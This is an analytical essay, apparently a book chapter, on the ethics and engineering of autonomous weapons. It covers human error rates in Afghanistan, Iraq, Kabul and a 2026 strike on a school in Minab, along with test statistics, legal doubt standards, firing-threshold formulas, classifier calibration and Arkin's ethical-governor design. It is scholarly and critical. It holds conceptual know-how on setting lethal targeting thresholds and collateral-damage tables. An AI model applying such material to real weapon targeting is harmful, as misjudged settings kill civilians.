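The argument for parity is that if a machine kills no more civilians than the soldiers it replaces, the civilians are no worse off and fewer soldiers die. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Lewis cites, hold that there is no moral dilemma in using the weapons if they pose less risk to noncombatants than human combatants do, though they also think states must make that risk as low as the technology feasibly allows. Lewis adds that if autonomous weapons did make fewer mistakes, the duty to take precautions might oblige a state to use them. Both arguments require the machine to do at least slightly better than people, so neither supports using one that only matches them.

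One reason to hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than human soldiers is that an error rate per attack doesn't account for the number of attacks. An army with cheap munitions and no crews to lose will probably attack more often. If it attacks ten times as often with the same error rate, it makes ten times as many mistakes, which leaves civilians under those attacks in more danger even though the weapons match the human standard.

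Soldiers have also done better than the law required. After an incident at Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, by American estimates, General Stanley McChrystal changed how the coalition in Afghanistan planned its operations. For instance, planners placed snipers in advance so that units would need artillery and bombs less. The coalition then killed fewer civilians, and Lewis reports no apparent rise in friendly casualties or drop in mission success. An army that wants its machines to match "human performance" therefore has to say whether it means performance before or after the change.

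Lewis also draws an argument from self-driving cars. A 2015 study found that they crashed five times as often as conventional cars, although they were never at fault. They obeyed the traffic rules but did not anticipate drivers who broke them. The figure is weak statistical evidence because it comes from the technology's early days, when the cars had driven little more than a million miles. Still, the example illustrates how a machine can follow every rule and have more accidents than people do. Deptula also looks beyond compliance in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He opposes a ban because he believes well-designed autonomous weapons, used by experienced people, could make the use of force more ethical.

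Parity is a reasonable minimum if the weapon is compared with whatever the commander would otherwise have used. A munition that does better than unguided artillery may still be the wrong choice when a remotely piloted drone with a good crew is available. But this comparison changes from one attack to the next and requires knowing how often each alternative goes wrong.

### What soldiers told the army in 2006

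Arkin's main evidence about human conduct is a survey of American troops in Iraq, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). It was the fourth in a series on the mental health of deployed troops and the first to cover battlefield ethics. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines answered the questionnaire in August and September 2006, and the team held interviews and focus groups.

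About 10 per cent of the troops, or roughly 180 people, reported mistreating civilians. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. In Arkin's list of the findings, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. More than a quarter had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do. Troops with high anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low anger, which supports Arkin's argument about emotion.

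The survey is weak evidence about targeting. It defined "mistreatment" as hitting or kicking a civilian, or damaging property, when it was not necessary. These are serious abuses, but hitting and kicking are not abuses an attack drone could commit, and the published findings do not include the rate at which troops fired at the wrong person. Many of the other questions were about attitudes. Sun Journal reports that 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of marines said torture should be allowed to save a comrade, but this does not show how many had tortured anyone.

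The sample also limits conclusions about the average soldier. Jelinek (2007) reported in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* that officials chose the units that had seen the most combat. Misconduct rose with combat and stress, so the figures are probably too high for the force as a whole. But people tend to under-report their own offences, and nobody can tell which bias is larger. The figures are also twenty years old, and the army revised its training in response to them. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, courses for junior leaders came to include more on battlefield ethics.

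### How careful forces kill civilians

Lewis's studies are closer to the question because they concern attacks. About half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from attacks on people whom the troops had mistaken for combatants, although many people assume that civilians usually die as collateral damage, when a bomb hits the right target and someone unseen is nearby. Soldiers also misidentify each other. In the 2003 Iraq campaign, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 per cent.

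People can make these mistakes without being cruel or even rushed. On 21 February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours in Uruzgan province. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the American team they were supposedly going to attack. Analysts studying the video elsewhere told the drone's crew that children were present. The crew did not pass this on, and its descriptions to the team on the ground were more alarming than the analysts' had been. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The helicopter pilots stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles, because Afghan women dressed that way.

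Better sensors would have done little to protect the Uruzgan passengers, since the analysts had already seen the children. The pilots stopped the attack because of the passengers' clothing, a cue nobody had told them in advance to look for. An autonomous weapon would have needed software that recognised the clothing and a rule that connected it with civilians.

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 was similar, though the operators had even more time to think. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and some 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack. They had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. A drone crew followed one for about eight hours while its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, ran errands and loaded containers of water, which those watching mistook for explosives.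 When he pulled into his family's courtyard, they fired a missile that killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

The Pentagon defended the strike for more than two weeks before admitting its mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before launch, though he said a viewer could easily miss the child in real time. On his findings, the operators met the legal standard but fell far short of the best a trained force can do, even though they had a clear view and were in no danger. The military was judging its own conduct, and a court might have been harsher.

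Kabul and Uruzgan fit Lewis's wider finding that, in Afghanistan, civilian casualty incidents occurred at ten times the rate with drones as with crewed aircraft, even though drones carried high-resolution cameras and weapons designed to limit collateral damage. He attributes part of the difference to complicated chains of command and poor information sharing, and cautions that the result is specific to that time and place. Humans decided when to fire from both kinds of aircraft. If the rate can vary tenfold with how human operators are organised, an autonomous weapon could have a much lower rate of incidents than one group of operators but a much higher rate than another.

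All this evidence comes from attacks that happened. Lewis finds that misidentification caused half of the casualties, which is a share of the mistakes, but the number of correct decisions remains unknown. If American posts in Kunar wrongly fired on one group of villagers with tools that year, their error rate was one in 1,000 if they watched 1,000 such groups, but one in ten if they watched only ten. Investigators visit the places where a missile fell, and they rarely report on a Corolla that a drone crew followed for an afternoon and left alone. Even an error rate per attack leaves out decisions to hold fire, which conservative rules are supposed to improve.

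### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Early reports put the death toll as high as 175. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that the attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A preliminary US inquiry found in March that American forces were responsible. By mid-October the Pentagon had not released its full report, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

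According to officials, the Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US intelligence records still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite pictures going back almost a decade showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays reports that an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The rush to prepare for the war left less time for checks, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials also pointed to earlier cuts in the staff responsible for protecting civilians.

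AI played a narrower role than many headlines suggested. US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps planners generate and rank targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel had relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In March, officials had thought new technology was an unlikely cause, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. No public evidence shows that software chose the school without human approval. The reported use of Tomahawks does not make this an autonomous weapon attack, since people had approved the site before launch.

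Minab therefore counts as a human error, but the people who made it used software that ranked targets for them. Few large targeting staffs in 2026 work without such help, which makes it harder for an army to find a human baseline to compare with an autonomous weapon. Bloomberg News reported in June that new US targeting doctrine, approved in April, warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" but also envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

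The legal standard is disputed here too. Pentagon investigators reportedly found a chain of failures. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike. If two sets of investigators can read one attack so differently, an engineer cannot simply look up what "no worse than a reasonable commander" requires. We also cannot tell from Minab how many of the other targets that day had equally old records that turned out to be correct, or how many a planner removed in time.

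### Three thousand trials without a mistake

Suppose the human rate were known, and soldiers attacked wrongly in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, an invented figure. A decision here means any occasion on which a soldier could fire and must choose whether to. An army wants to show by testing that its machine does no worse.

If the machine's true rate were also 1 in 1,000, it would get through a single trial without a wrongful attack with probability 0.999, and through *n* independent trials with probability 0.999ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, the army needs a clean run so long that a machine with that rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing it:

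0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

To show that it is at least as good as soldiers, the machine must complete about 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack. This figure comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that divides 3 by the error rate to be ruled out, here 1 in 1,000. If the machine makes one mistake, the army needs just over 4,700 trials in all. To show that the machine is ten times better than soldiers, it needs about 30,000 without a mistake.

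Good machines can fail this test. One with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one mistake in 3,000 trials, and one exactly as good as the soldiers would pass only one time in twenty. A machine that never fired would pass every time, so the trials have to include lawful targets, and the testers have to count missed engagements as well.

The calculation also treats the human rate as known exactly. If researchers had observed 10,000 human decisions and found ten wrongful attacks, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 540. To be safe, the army would have to assume the lowest rate in that range, which would require more than 6,000 trials without a wrongful attack.

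Running three thousand trials is feasible, especially in simulation, but it is difficult to make them resemble the war in which the army will use the weapon. Suppose the machine gets 5 per cent of hard encounters wrong, such as those with a farmer carrying a tool near a recent ambush, and never errs on the rest. Tests that include no hard encounters will show no errors. If 2 per cent of encounters are hard, the machine's overall error rate is 1 in 1,000. If the next war is fought among villages and 20 per cent of encounters are hard, the same machine's error rate is 1 in 100.

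Nobody knows the right mix of test situations in advance, and the enemy can change it. Lewis notes that in Iraq in 2003, regular troops usually wore uniforms and stayed away from civilian areas, while the Fedayeen Saddam, a paramilitary force, fought in civilian clothes. A sample from one part of that campaign would have been a poor guide to another. Opponents who learn what the software looks for will hide it or put it where civilians are. Testers cannot expose civilians to live weapons, so they use actors, dummies and simulations, which contain only the situations that somebody thought to include. Running thirty scenes a hundred times each does not amount to 3,000 independent trials. If a software update changes the machine's behaviour, the earlier trials no longer fully apply. Lewis expects traditional testing to be unsuitable for systems that keep adapting after testing.

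A partial remedy is to test soldiers and the machine on the same recorded scenes and compare their answers, which would at least supply the missing count of correct decisions to hold fire. But soldiers in a simulator are rested and safe, so their results would be closer to those of the best-trained force than to those of an average one. Lewis recommends comparing the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons in actual operations. This would measure errors under combat conditions, but the army would learn the machine's error rate only after the machine had killed people by mistake.

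### Who the mistakes fall on

Even a perfectly measured average error rate would not show who bears the errors. Suppose that soldiers and a machine each face 10,000 decisions and each make ten wrongful attacks. The soldiers' mistakes are spread across the population, while the machine's are all attacks on farmers carrying long tools, who account for 500 of its encounters. Both have an average error rate of 1 in 1,000, but a farmer with a hoe has a 1 in 50 chance of being attacked each time he meets any copy of the machine. Farmers might learn to leave their tools at home, but only if they knew that the tools were triggering the attacks.

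The averages also give every decision equal weight, although some decisions kill many more people than others. The attack in Kunar killed one girl and the attack in Minab killed more than 150 people, but each could count as one wrongful engagement. A machine that made half as many mistakes as a human targeting staff could still kill more civilians if its mistakes involved buildings and the staff's involved single vehicles. Counting deaths instead would correct for this, but a few very large strikes would then dominate the figures, and an army would need far more than 3,000 trials to learn anything about those strikes.

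## How certain a weapon must be before it fires

Target-recognition software compares sensor data with the examples it learned from and usually produces a score, such as 0.93, for how likely an object is to be a tank. Before launch, somebody has to set the weapon's firing threshold, the minimum estimated probability that a target is lawful at which the weapon may attack. Raising this threshold is the simplest way to make a weapon more conservative than the law, but an army can't tell whether a threshold is conservative unless it knows how much certainty the law requires.

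### The benefit of the doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) applies a similar rule to objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. An attacker who is unsure whether such an object is being used for military action must presume that it is not.

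Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, point out in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) that the second rule does not extend to things without a purely civilian purpose, including means of transport. The rule would therefore not cover the targets of a munition built to attack vehicles. But Schmitt and Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), think it self-evident that doubt can rule out an attack on other objects too.

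Read literally, the two articles would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained, and no army fights that way. The diplomats who drafted the Protocol in the 1970s did not settle how much doubt should rule out an attack. They rejected an Australian amendment that would have protected a person of doubtful status until that status was "otherwise established", and a Belgian and British one that would have protected him until there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act.

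States have since filled the gap in different ways. Britain presumes that a person is a civilian only if the doubt is "substantial", and adds that this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Norway's manual requires attackers to weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The ICRC's guidance on direct participation in hostilities calls for as much certainty as can reasonably be achieved, given the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do. The only widely agreed minimum is that nobody may attack on mere speculation.

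The United States, which never ratified the Protocol, long denied that it had to presume people were civilians. From 2015, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual maintained that customary law contained no such presumption, and that one would demand more certainty than war allows. It also warned that enemy fighters might exploit a presumption by mixing with civilians. Just Security's *Clear Error in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* argued that this position rested on basic legal errors, including improper citation of sources.

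The Pentagon reversed its position in an update to its Law of War Manual on 31 July 2023. The update requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information "indicates" that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, described this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, and added that it does not stop commanders from making timely decisions in high-intensity conflicts.

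Nasu and Watts object that the Protocol's rules apply only once there is doubt, whereas the American presumption applies from the start, so soldiers must treat everything around them as civilian until they learn otherwise. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) warns that the change could endanger civilians and soldiers alike. According to an analysis in Lawfare, less is likely to change, partly because the 2016 edition had already all but stated the presumption.

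*Lawfare*'s view seems closer to the truth, because the new text changes a commander's starting assumption but barely changes how much evidence he needs. As a commentary in *Articles of War* notes, the Manual still requires no fixed standard of proof and allows attacks despite some doubt. A programmer relying on the word "indicates" could defend a confidence threshold of 0.6 or 0.99. The Manual treats identification standards stricter than the law as a matter of policy, and armies have used such standards. In 2013, for example, the White House required "near certainty" about the target for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones.

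### Belief or balance

In *Killing in the Fog of War*, the legal philosopher Adil Haque (2012) argues that a soldier may not intentionally kill someone he believes to be a civilian, or someone he does not reasonably believe to be a combatant. Haque starts from this minimum, which no military gain can lower, and rejects the idea that the required certainty should simply follow from weighing military against humanitarian interests.

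In his later book, as Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, a belief that someone is a lawful target is reasonable only if the evidence for it clearly outweighs the evidence against it. The evidence must also be substantial enough to justify forming any belief instead of suspending judgement. This second requirement is easy to overlook in software, because a classifier can produce a score of 0.97 from ten blurred pixels as readily as from a minute of clear video.

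Above the minimum, the certainty Haque requires depends on how much harm would result from wrongly attacking or wrongly holding fire. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they currently threaten nobody, he may attack only if he is reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, which is Haque's highest level of certainty. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, he must be reasonably confident that they are. If they seem about to attack many more, a reasonable belief is enough. The required certainty rises quickly as the danger falls, because Haque holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one. Soldiers who cannot reach the required certainty, or will not take the risks needed to reach it, must hold fire.

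Schmitt and Schauss argue that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They compare the value of the effect the attacker wants, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, with the harm of mistakenly hitting a protected person or object, multiplied by the probability of that mistake. Disrupting the enemy's command during a battle might justify an attack despite a considerable chance of error, while the same chance of error might rule out an attack on an ordinary fighter. They set no threshold and warn that using their formulae mechanically would badly distort their intent.

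Defenders of balancing say it is closer to the law that states accept, and complain that Haque brings in ideas from outside that law. Haque's best argument against balancing is that it could let soldiers intentionally kill someone who is probably a civilian if the target is important enough. *Deontological Distinction in War*, a 2019 reply to Haque, keeps a fixed minimum but moves it to the preponderance of the evidence, the civil-court standard under which a claim must be more likely true than false (a probability above 0.5).

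### From a balance to a number

A weapon cannot carry out "reasonably convinced", so its makers need a number, and the usual way to get one is to compare the expected gain from firing with the expected harm. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *B* the value of a lawful hit and *C* the harm of a wrongful one. Holding fire counts as zero. Firing is then worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*,

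which is positive only if *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a wrongful hit is as bad as a lawful one is good, the weapon may fire when the probability that the target is lawful is above 0.5. If a wrongful hit is 19 times as bad (*C* = 19*B*), the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

Schmitt and Schauss's comparison reduces to the same formula if the strike is equally likely to kill the person whether he is a combatant or a civilian, because that probability then cancels out. Their *B* is smaller when killing the target may not achieve what the commander wants, for instance because the enemy will replace a dead leader within days. Neither formula includes bystanders near a correctly identified target, whom the rule of proportionality protects separately.

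The formula also illustrates Haque's concern. If hitting an insurgent commander is worth four times the harm of killing a civilian, the threshold drops to 0.2, and the weapon may attack a man who is four times as likely to be a civilian as the commander. Engineers can prevent this by setting a fixed minimum, so that a valuable target never lowers the threshold below, say, 0.95, though an ordinary target could still raise it.

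It is often wrong to assign a value of zero to holding fire, because if the man in the car really is a bomber, sparing him may lead to deaths. If *M* is that loss, the threshold becomes *C* / (*B* + *M* + *C*), because firing at a real bomber now brings the gain *B* and avoids the loss *M*. For a soldier at a checkpoint with *C* = 19*B* and *M* = 19*B*, the threshold falls from 0.95 to about 0.49. For a robot standing alone, *M* is little more than the price of the robot, and the threshold stays near 0.95. This calculation expresses Arkin's argument about self-sacrifice in numbers, and it fails in the same case, because *M* is large again when troops or civilians are standing behind the robot.

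The formula also assumes that the weapon has to decide now. If it could circle once more and get a clearer view, the legal duty to take feasible precautions may require another look, even when the score is already above the threshold.

### Who decides how bad a mistake is

*C* cannot be measured, because it expresses how much worse an army considers killing a civilian than letting an enemy go. A government or a senior commander should choose it, but an engineer can easily end up doing so by picking 0.9 because that value gives good results on the test range. The law professor Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, wrote *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025) for weapons developers and the officials who set their performance requirements.

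Whoever sets the threshold can also change it. In *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, Rose and Allam (2026) report that the US defence secretary dismantled the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, that the military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since then, and that the reaction may lead to a partial restoration. The programme did not set thresholds for autonomous weapons. But if an army's effort to protect civilians can change this much in a couple of years, so can a threshold in a settings file, and far fewer people would notice.

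Some people reject any such exchange. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, some delegates complained that proportionality compared things with no common measure, and feared that a claim of military advantage could always outweigh harm to civilians. Schmitt and Schauss concede that nobody can express the value of an attack mathematically. Haque objects instead that killing an innocent person and sparing a dangerous one are different kinds of loss, so nobody should add them together.

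All of them face the difficulty that a weapon with a threshold of 0.95 behaves as it would if its makers had decided that *C* = 19*B*, even if nobody considered the trade-off. Haque's followers could answer that 0.95 is only the closest number to what a conscientious person would call a firm belief, and that nobody needs to regard 19 lawful hits as making up for one dead civilian. That seems coherent, and it gives engineers a reason not to lower the threshold when targets become more valuable, but it leaves open whether a firm belief starts at 0.95 or at 0.99.

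### The same classifier in two places

Even with an agreed threshold, a weapon needs a good estimate of *p*, and accuracy figures are a poor guide to it. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in a district are combatants, and a classifier detects 95 per cent of combatants and correctly clears 99 per cent of civilians. It flags 95 combatants, but it also flags 99 civilians, which is 1 per cent of the 9,900 in the district. Slightly more than half of the 194 people it marks as targets are therefore civilians, even though it is 99 per cent accurate on civilians.

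If the same cameras and software are used on a stretch of front line where 9,000 of the 10,000 people are combatants, the system flags 8,550 combatants and 10 of the 1,000 civilians. Only about one flagged person in 850 is a civilian. The only difference from the earlier case is the base rate, the share of combatants among the people in the area.

To reach a threshold of 0.95 in the first district while still finding 95 combatants, the classifier can flag at most five of the 9,900 civilians, which means clearing 99.95 per cent of them. To reach 0.99, it can flag only one. Demonstrating error rates that low requires testing the classifier on thousands of civilian cases.

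Trumbull's article describes a similar case, a hypothetical drone that correctly identifies 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it flies over 100 armoured vehicles and ten buses, it will attack 99 of the vehicles and one bus. If it flies over ten armoured vehicles and 100 buses, it will attack about ten of each. Trumbull would reduce the danger by using the drone at night and keeping it away from schools. These limits, discussed in a later section, change the mix of vehicles the drone encounters without making it more accurate.

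Somebody therefore has to estimate the base rate from intelligence reports, which can be wrong. The base rate also changes during the day. A road that carries mostly military lorries at three in the morning may be full of farmers at seven. A weapon that has no estimate will in effect use the proportions in its training data, which an engineer may have set at half combatants and half civilians because that made training easier.

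On a test set of 5,000 combatants and 5,000 civilians, the classifier described above would flag 4,750 combatants and 50 civilians. Since 99 per cent of those flags would be right, developers taking that shortcut might give every flag a confidence of 0.99. In the district with 100 combatants, every flagged person would then pass a threshold of 0.95, although half of them would be civilians.

### Calibration and the option not to answer

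A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9 should be targets. Calibration is different from accuracy. Software that gave everyone in the first district a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated, because 1 per cent of them are combatants, but it could not tell combatants from civilians. A useful weapon needs calibrated scores that also put most combatants near 1 and most civilians near 0.

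When scores are calibrated, the threshold works as the formula predicts. Suppose a weapon meets 1,000 people, of whom 563 are combatants. It scores 200 people at 0.995, 200 at 0.97, 100 at 0.9, 100 at 0.6 and 400 at 0.05. These invented figures illustrate the tradeoff an army makes when it moves the threshold.

| Firing threshold | Harm it implies | People attacked | Wrongful engagements | Missed engagements |
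|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | *C* = *B* | 600 | 57 | 20 |
| 0.8 | *C* = 4*B* | 500 | 17 | 80 |
| 0.95 | *C* = 19*B* | 400 | 7 | 170 |
| 0.99 | *C* = 99*B* | 200 | 1 | 364 |

Each increase in the threshold saves fewer civilians and forgoes more attacks on combatants than the one before. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 prevents 40 wrongful engagements and 60 lawful ones. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 prevents six wrongful engagements and 194 lawful ones, or about 32 lawful attacks for each civilian spared. An army that put *C* at 19*B* would refuse that last increase, but one that put it at 99*B* would accept it. An army can choose among these tradeoffs by changing the threshold, but a better classifier would improve the results at every threshold.

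The weapon can also abstain, which means giving no classification rather than a low score. A score of 0.5 may mean that the evidence is plentiful but divided, as with a man in half a uniform carrying a rifle, or that there is hardly any evidence, because of dust on the lens. A classifier with only the classes "tank" and "tractor" has to divide its confidence between them even when the camera shows a fairground ride, and it may give "tank" 0.98. Engineers can add a separate check that forbids an attack if the image does not resemble anything in the training data. This is close to Haque's second test, under which thin evidence should produce no belief at all.

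Abstaining has drawbacks that are easy to underestimate. If the check rejects every unusual image, the weapon will also abstain from firing at tanks under camouflage nets, which are the ones an enemy will send. A commander whose munitions keep coming back or crashing unused will ask for a looser setting. What the weapon should do after it abstains depends on who is waiting for its help.

### How well stated confidence holds up

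Neural networks, the software behind most image recognition, do not automatically produce calibrated scores. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the image classifiers of the time typically gave scores higher than their accuracy justified. Rescaling all the scores by a single number removed most of this error, as long as the new images resembled those used to choose the number.

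Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues then tested classifiers under distribution shift, when the images in use differ from those in training. For *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), they degraded images step by step, for instance with blur and noise. The classifiers made more mistakes as the damage grew, but their confidence did not fall enough to match. The single-number correction worked well on clean images and much less well on degraded ones. Pooling the answers of separately trained networks worked best, though its results also got worse as the damage grew.

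Later designs seem to have improved. Matthias Minderer and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that some of the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, and that they lost less of their calibration under shift than older ones had. Overconfidence therefore does not seem to be a fixed property of the technology. All three teams worked with public image collections for which the right answers were already known. Their results show that calibration can fail under shift and that the choice of design matters, but an army cannot use them to work out how far to trust a particular drone's scores over a particular town in winter.

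An army could test a weapon's confidence scores itself. If the weapon correctly identifies all of about 300 objects it scores above 0.99, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 such identifications are wrong. Three hundred is a modest number, but the army would need a new set of objects for each season, camera and kind of terrain, and would have to find out what each object really was.

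In war, it is difficult to find out whether a target was correctly identified. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017. According to Just Security, they found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Many of the deaths seemed to result from flawed or outdated intelligence that led the coalition to mistake civilians for combatants. Anyone who calibrated a targeting system with the coalition's records would have counted many of these mistakes as successes, and the software would have assigned higher confidence to the kinds of cases that people had got wrong.

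### Why a high threshold may not help

A threshold stops only mistakes that have low scores. The weapon in the table, set to 0.99, makes one wrongful engagement in 200. Suppose it learned to associate a certain surplus army jacket with fighters, and a trader then sells the same jackets to farmers. Of the next 200 people it scores at 0.995, 40 are civilians, and the weapon attacks all 40. Raising the threshold to 0.999 would prevent those attacks, but it would also prevent the attacks on the other 160 people. No threshold can separate the farmers from the fighters, because the software doesn't use the information that would distinguish them and gives all 200 people the same score.

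The formula also fails. With *C* = 99*B*, the weapon should not fire at anyone whose true probability of being a combatant is below 0.99, but for this group it is 0.8. The army has chosen a very cautious value for *C*, but the weapon behaves as if its makers had set *C* at 4*B* or less. An observer who inspected the settings would see only the cautious value. A threshold inside an ethical governor has the same weakness, because the governor can only compare the score it receives with the required score.

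Repeated observations do not necessarily make an identification more reliable. Suppose one video frame favours "combatant" over "civilian" by four to one. If the software starts at even odds and treats five such frames as independent evidence, the odds rise to 4⁵, or 1,024 to one, which is a confidence of 0.999. But if all five frames favour "combatant" because of the same jacket, the last four add almost no evidence. A swarm of drones running the same software has this problem on a larger scale, because fifty of them can agree by making the same error.

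A second source of evidence is more useful if it tends to fail for different reasons than the first. Radar will not mistake a farmer for a fighter because of his jacket, but it may because of his metal tools. The strike on the school in Minab shows how valuable independent evidence can be, even when people make the decision. More confidence in the outdated US records would only have made the strike more likely. But the school was clearly labelled on maps, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos*. A rule forbidding any attack while a current map and the target list disagreed could have been applied without estimating a probability.

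## Prohibitions built into the weapon's software

A prohibition stops the weapon from firing whenever a certain condition holds, however high the score. One example is a rule against attacking while a map and a target list disagree. Arkin's team worked out in detail how a weapon could apply such rules, and in 2009 it built a prototype of his ethical governor and tested it on a simulated drone.

### How the governor reaches a decision

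The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software proposes an attack, the governor first turns sensor data into true-or-false statements. The perception software supplies a class for each object, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty. If the certainty reaches a threshold that people set before the mission, the governor records that the target "is discriminated", meaning identified well enough to attack. It also uses maps and orders to add statements such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a cultural landmark". The statements don't include the measure of certainty, so a target that barely reached the threshold produces the same statement as one that passed easily.

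Each prohibition is a short record with a description in words, a note of the law or order behind it, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical formula. The formula for cultural property is "target discriminated AND target near a cultural landmark". If any active formula is true, the governor blocks the attack. Prohibitions from the laws of war sit in a permanent store, which nobody can change without special two-key permission. Prohibitions from the rules of engagement go into a second store, which operators fill for each mission.

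Even if an attack breaks no prohibition, the governor blocks it unless it is required by an obligation, an order such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Arkin, Wagner and Duncan defend this test in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, arguing that permission alone is not reason enough for a robot to kill. The laws of war determine what the robot may never do, and the rules of engagement state where and when it must use force. Before the mission, the operator must read every obligation and tick a box to accept it, so that a person has taken responsibility for each reason the robot may have to fire.

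The most conservative part of the design is the requirement that a written order cover the type of target. The law lets a soldier attack an enemy army cook carrying water, but the software governor would block the attack unless a written order covered cooks.

In the last step, the software searches for a weapon and a release point. It starts with the weapon most effective against the target and tries the positions from which that weapon would destroy it. It discards any position that breaks a prohibition, for instance because the blast would damage a hospital. For each remaining position, it adds the estimated casualties and damage to buildings into a total that the program labels "carnage", and it keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the importance of the target, or if no position is allowed, the software moves to the next most effective weapon. If no weapon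 is acceptable, there is no attack.

A table sets how much collateral damage the governor will allow, based on the military necessity of the target.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
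| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's team made up the values for the demonstration, but an army that built a governor would need a similar table, and the bottom row shows how easily one can go wrong. At level 5 the software permits "high" collateral damage with no ceiling. The law forbids excessive harm even when the target is extremely valuable, so the governor could allow an attack that the law forbids, and the table would not be a conservative rule. Changing the last cell to "forbidden" would help, but the permitted harm would still depend heavily on whoever assigns the level, because an officer who raises a convoy from level 2 to level 3 also raises the permitted harm from low to medium.

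An attack goes ahead only if it passes every test. Otherwise the drone continues its mission, and the governor reports which constraint stopped the attack so that the drone's planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative.

### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's team described two simulated missions in detail. In both, an uncrewed aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs flew over two kill zones, looking for enemy troops and vehicles. The targets were fairly unimportant, at level 2. The programmers had the underlying software propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have proposals to evaluate.

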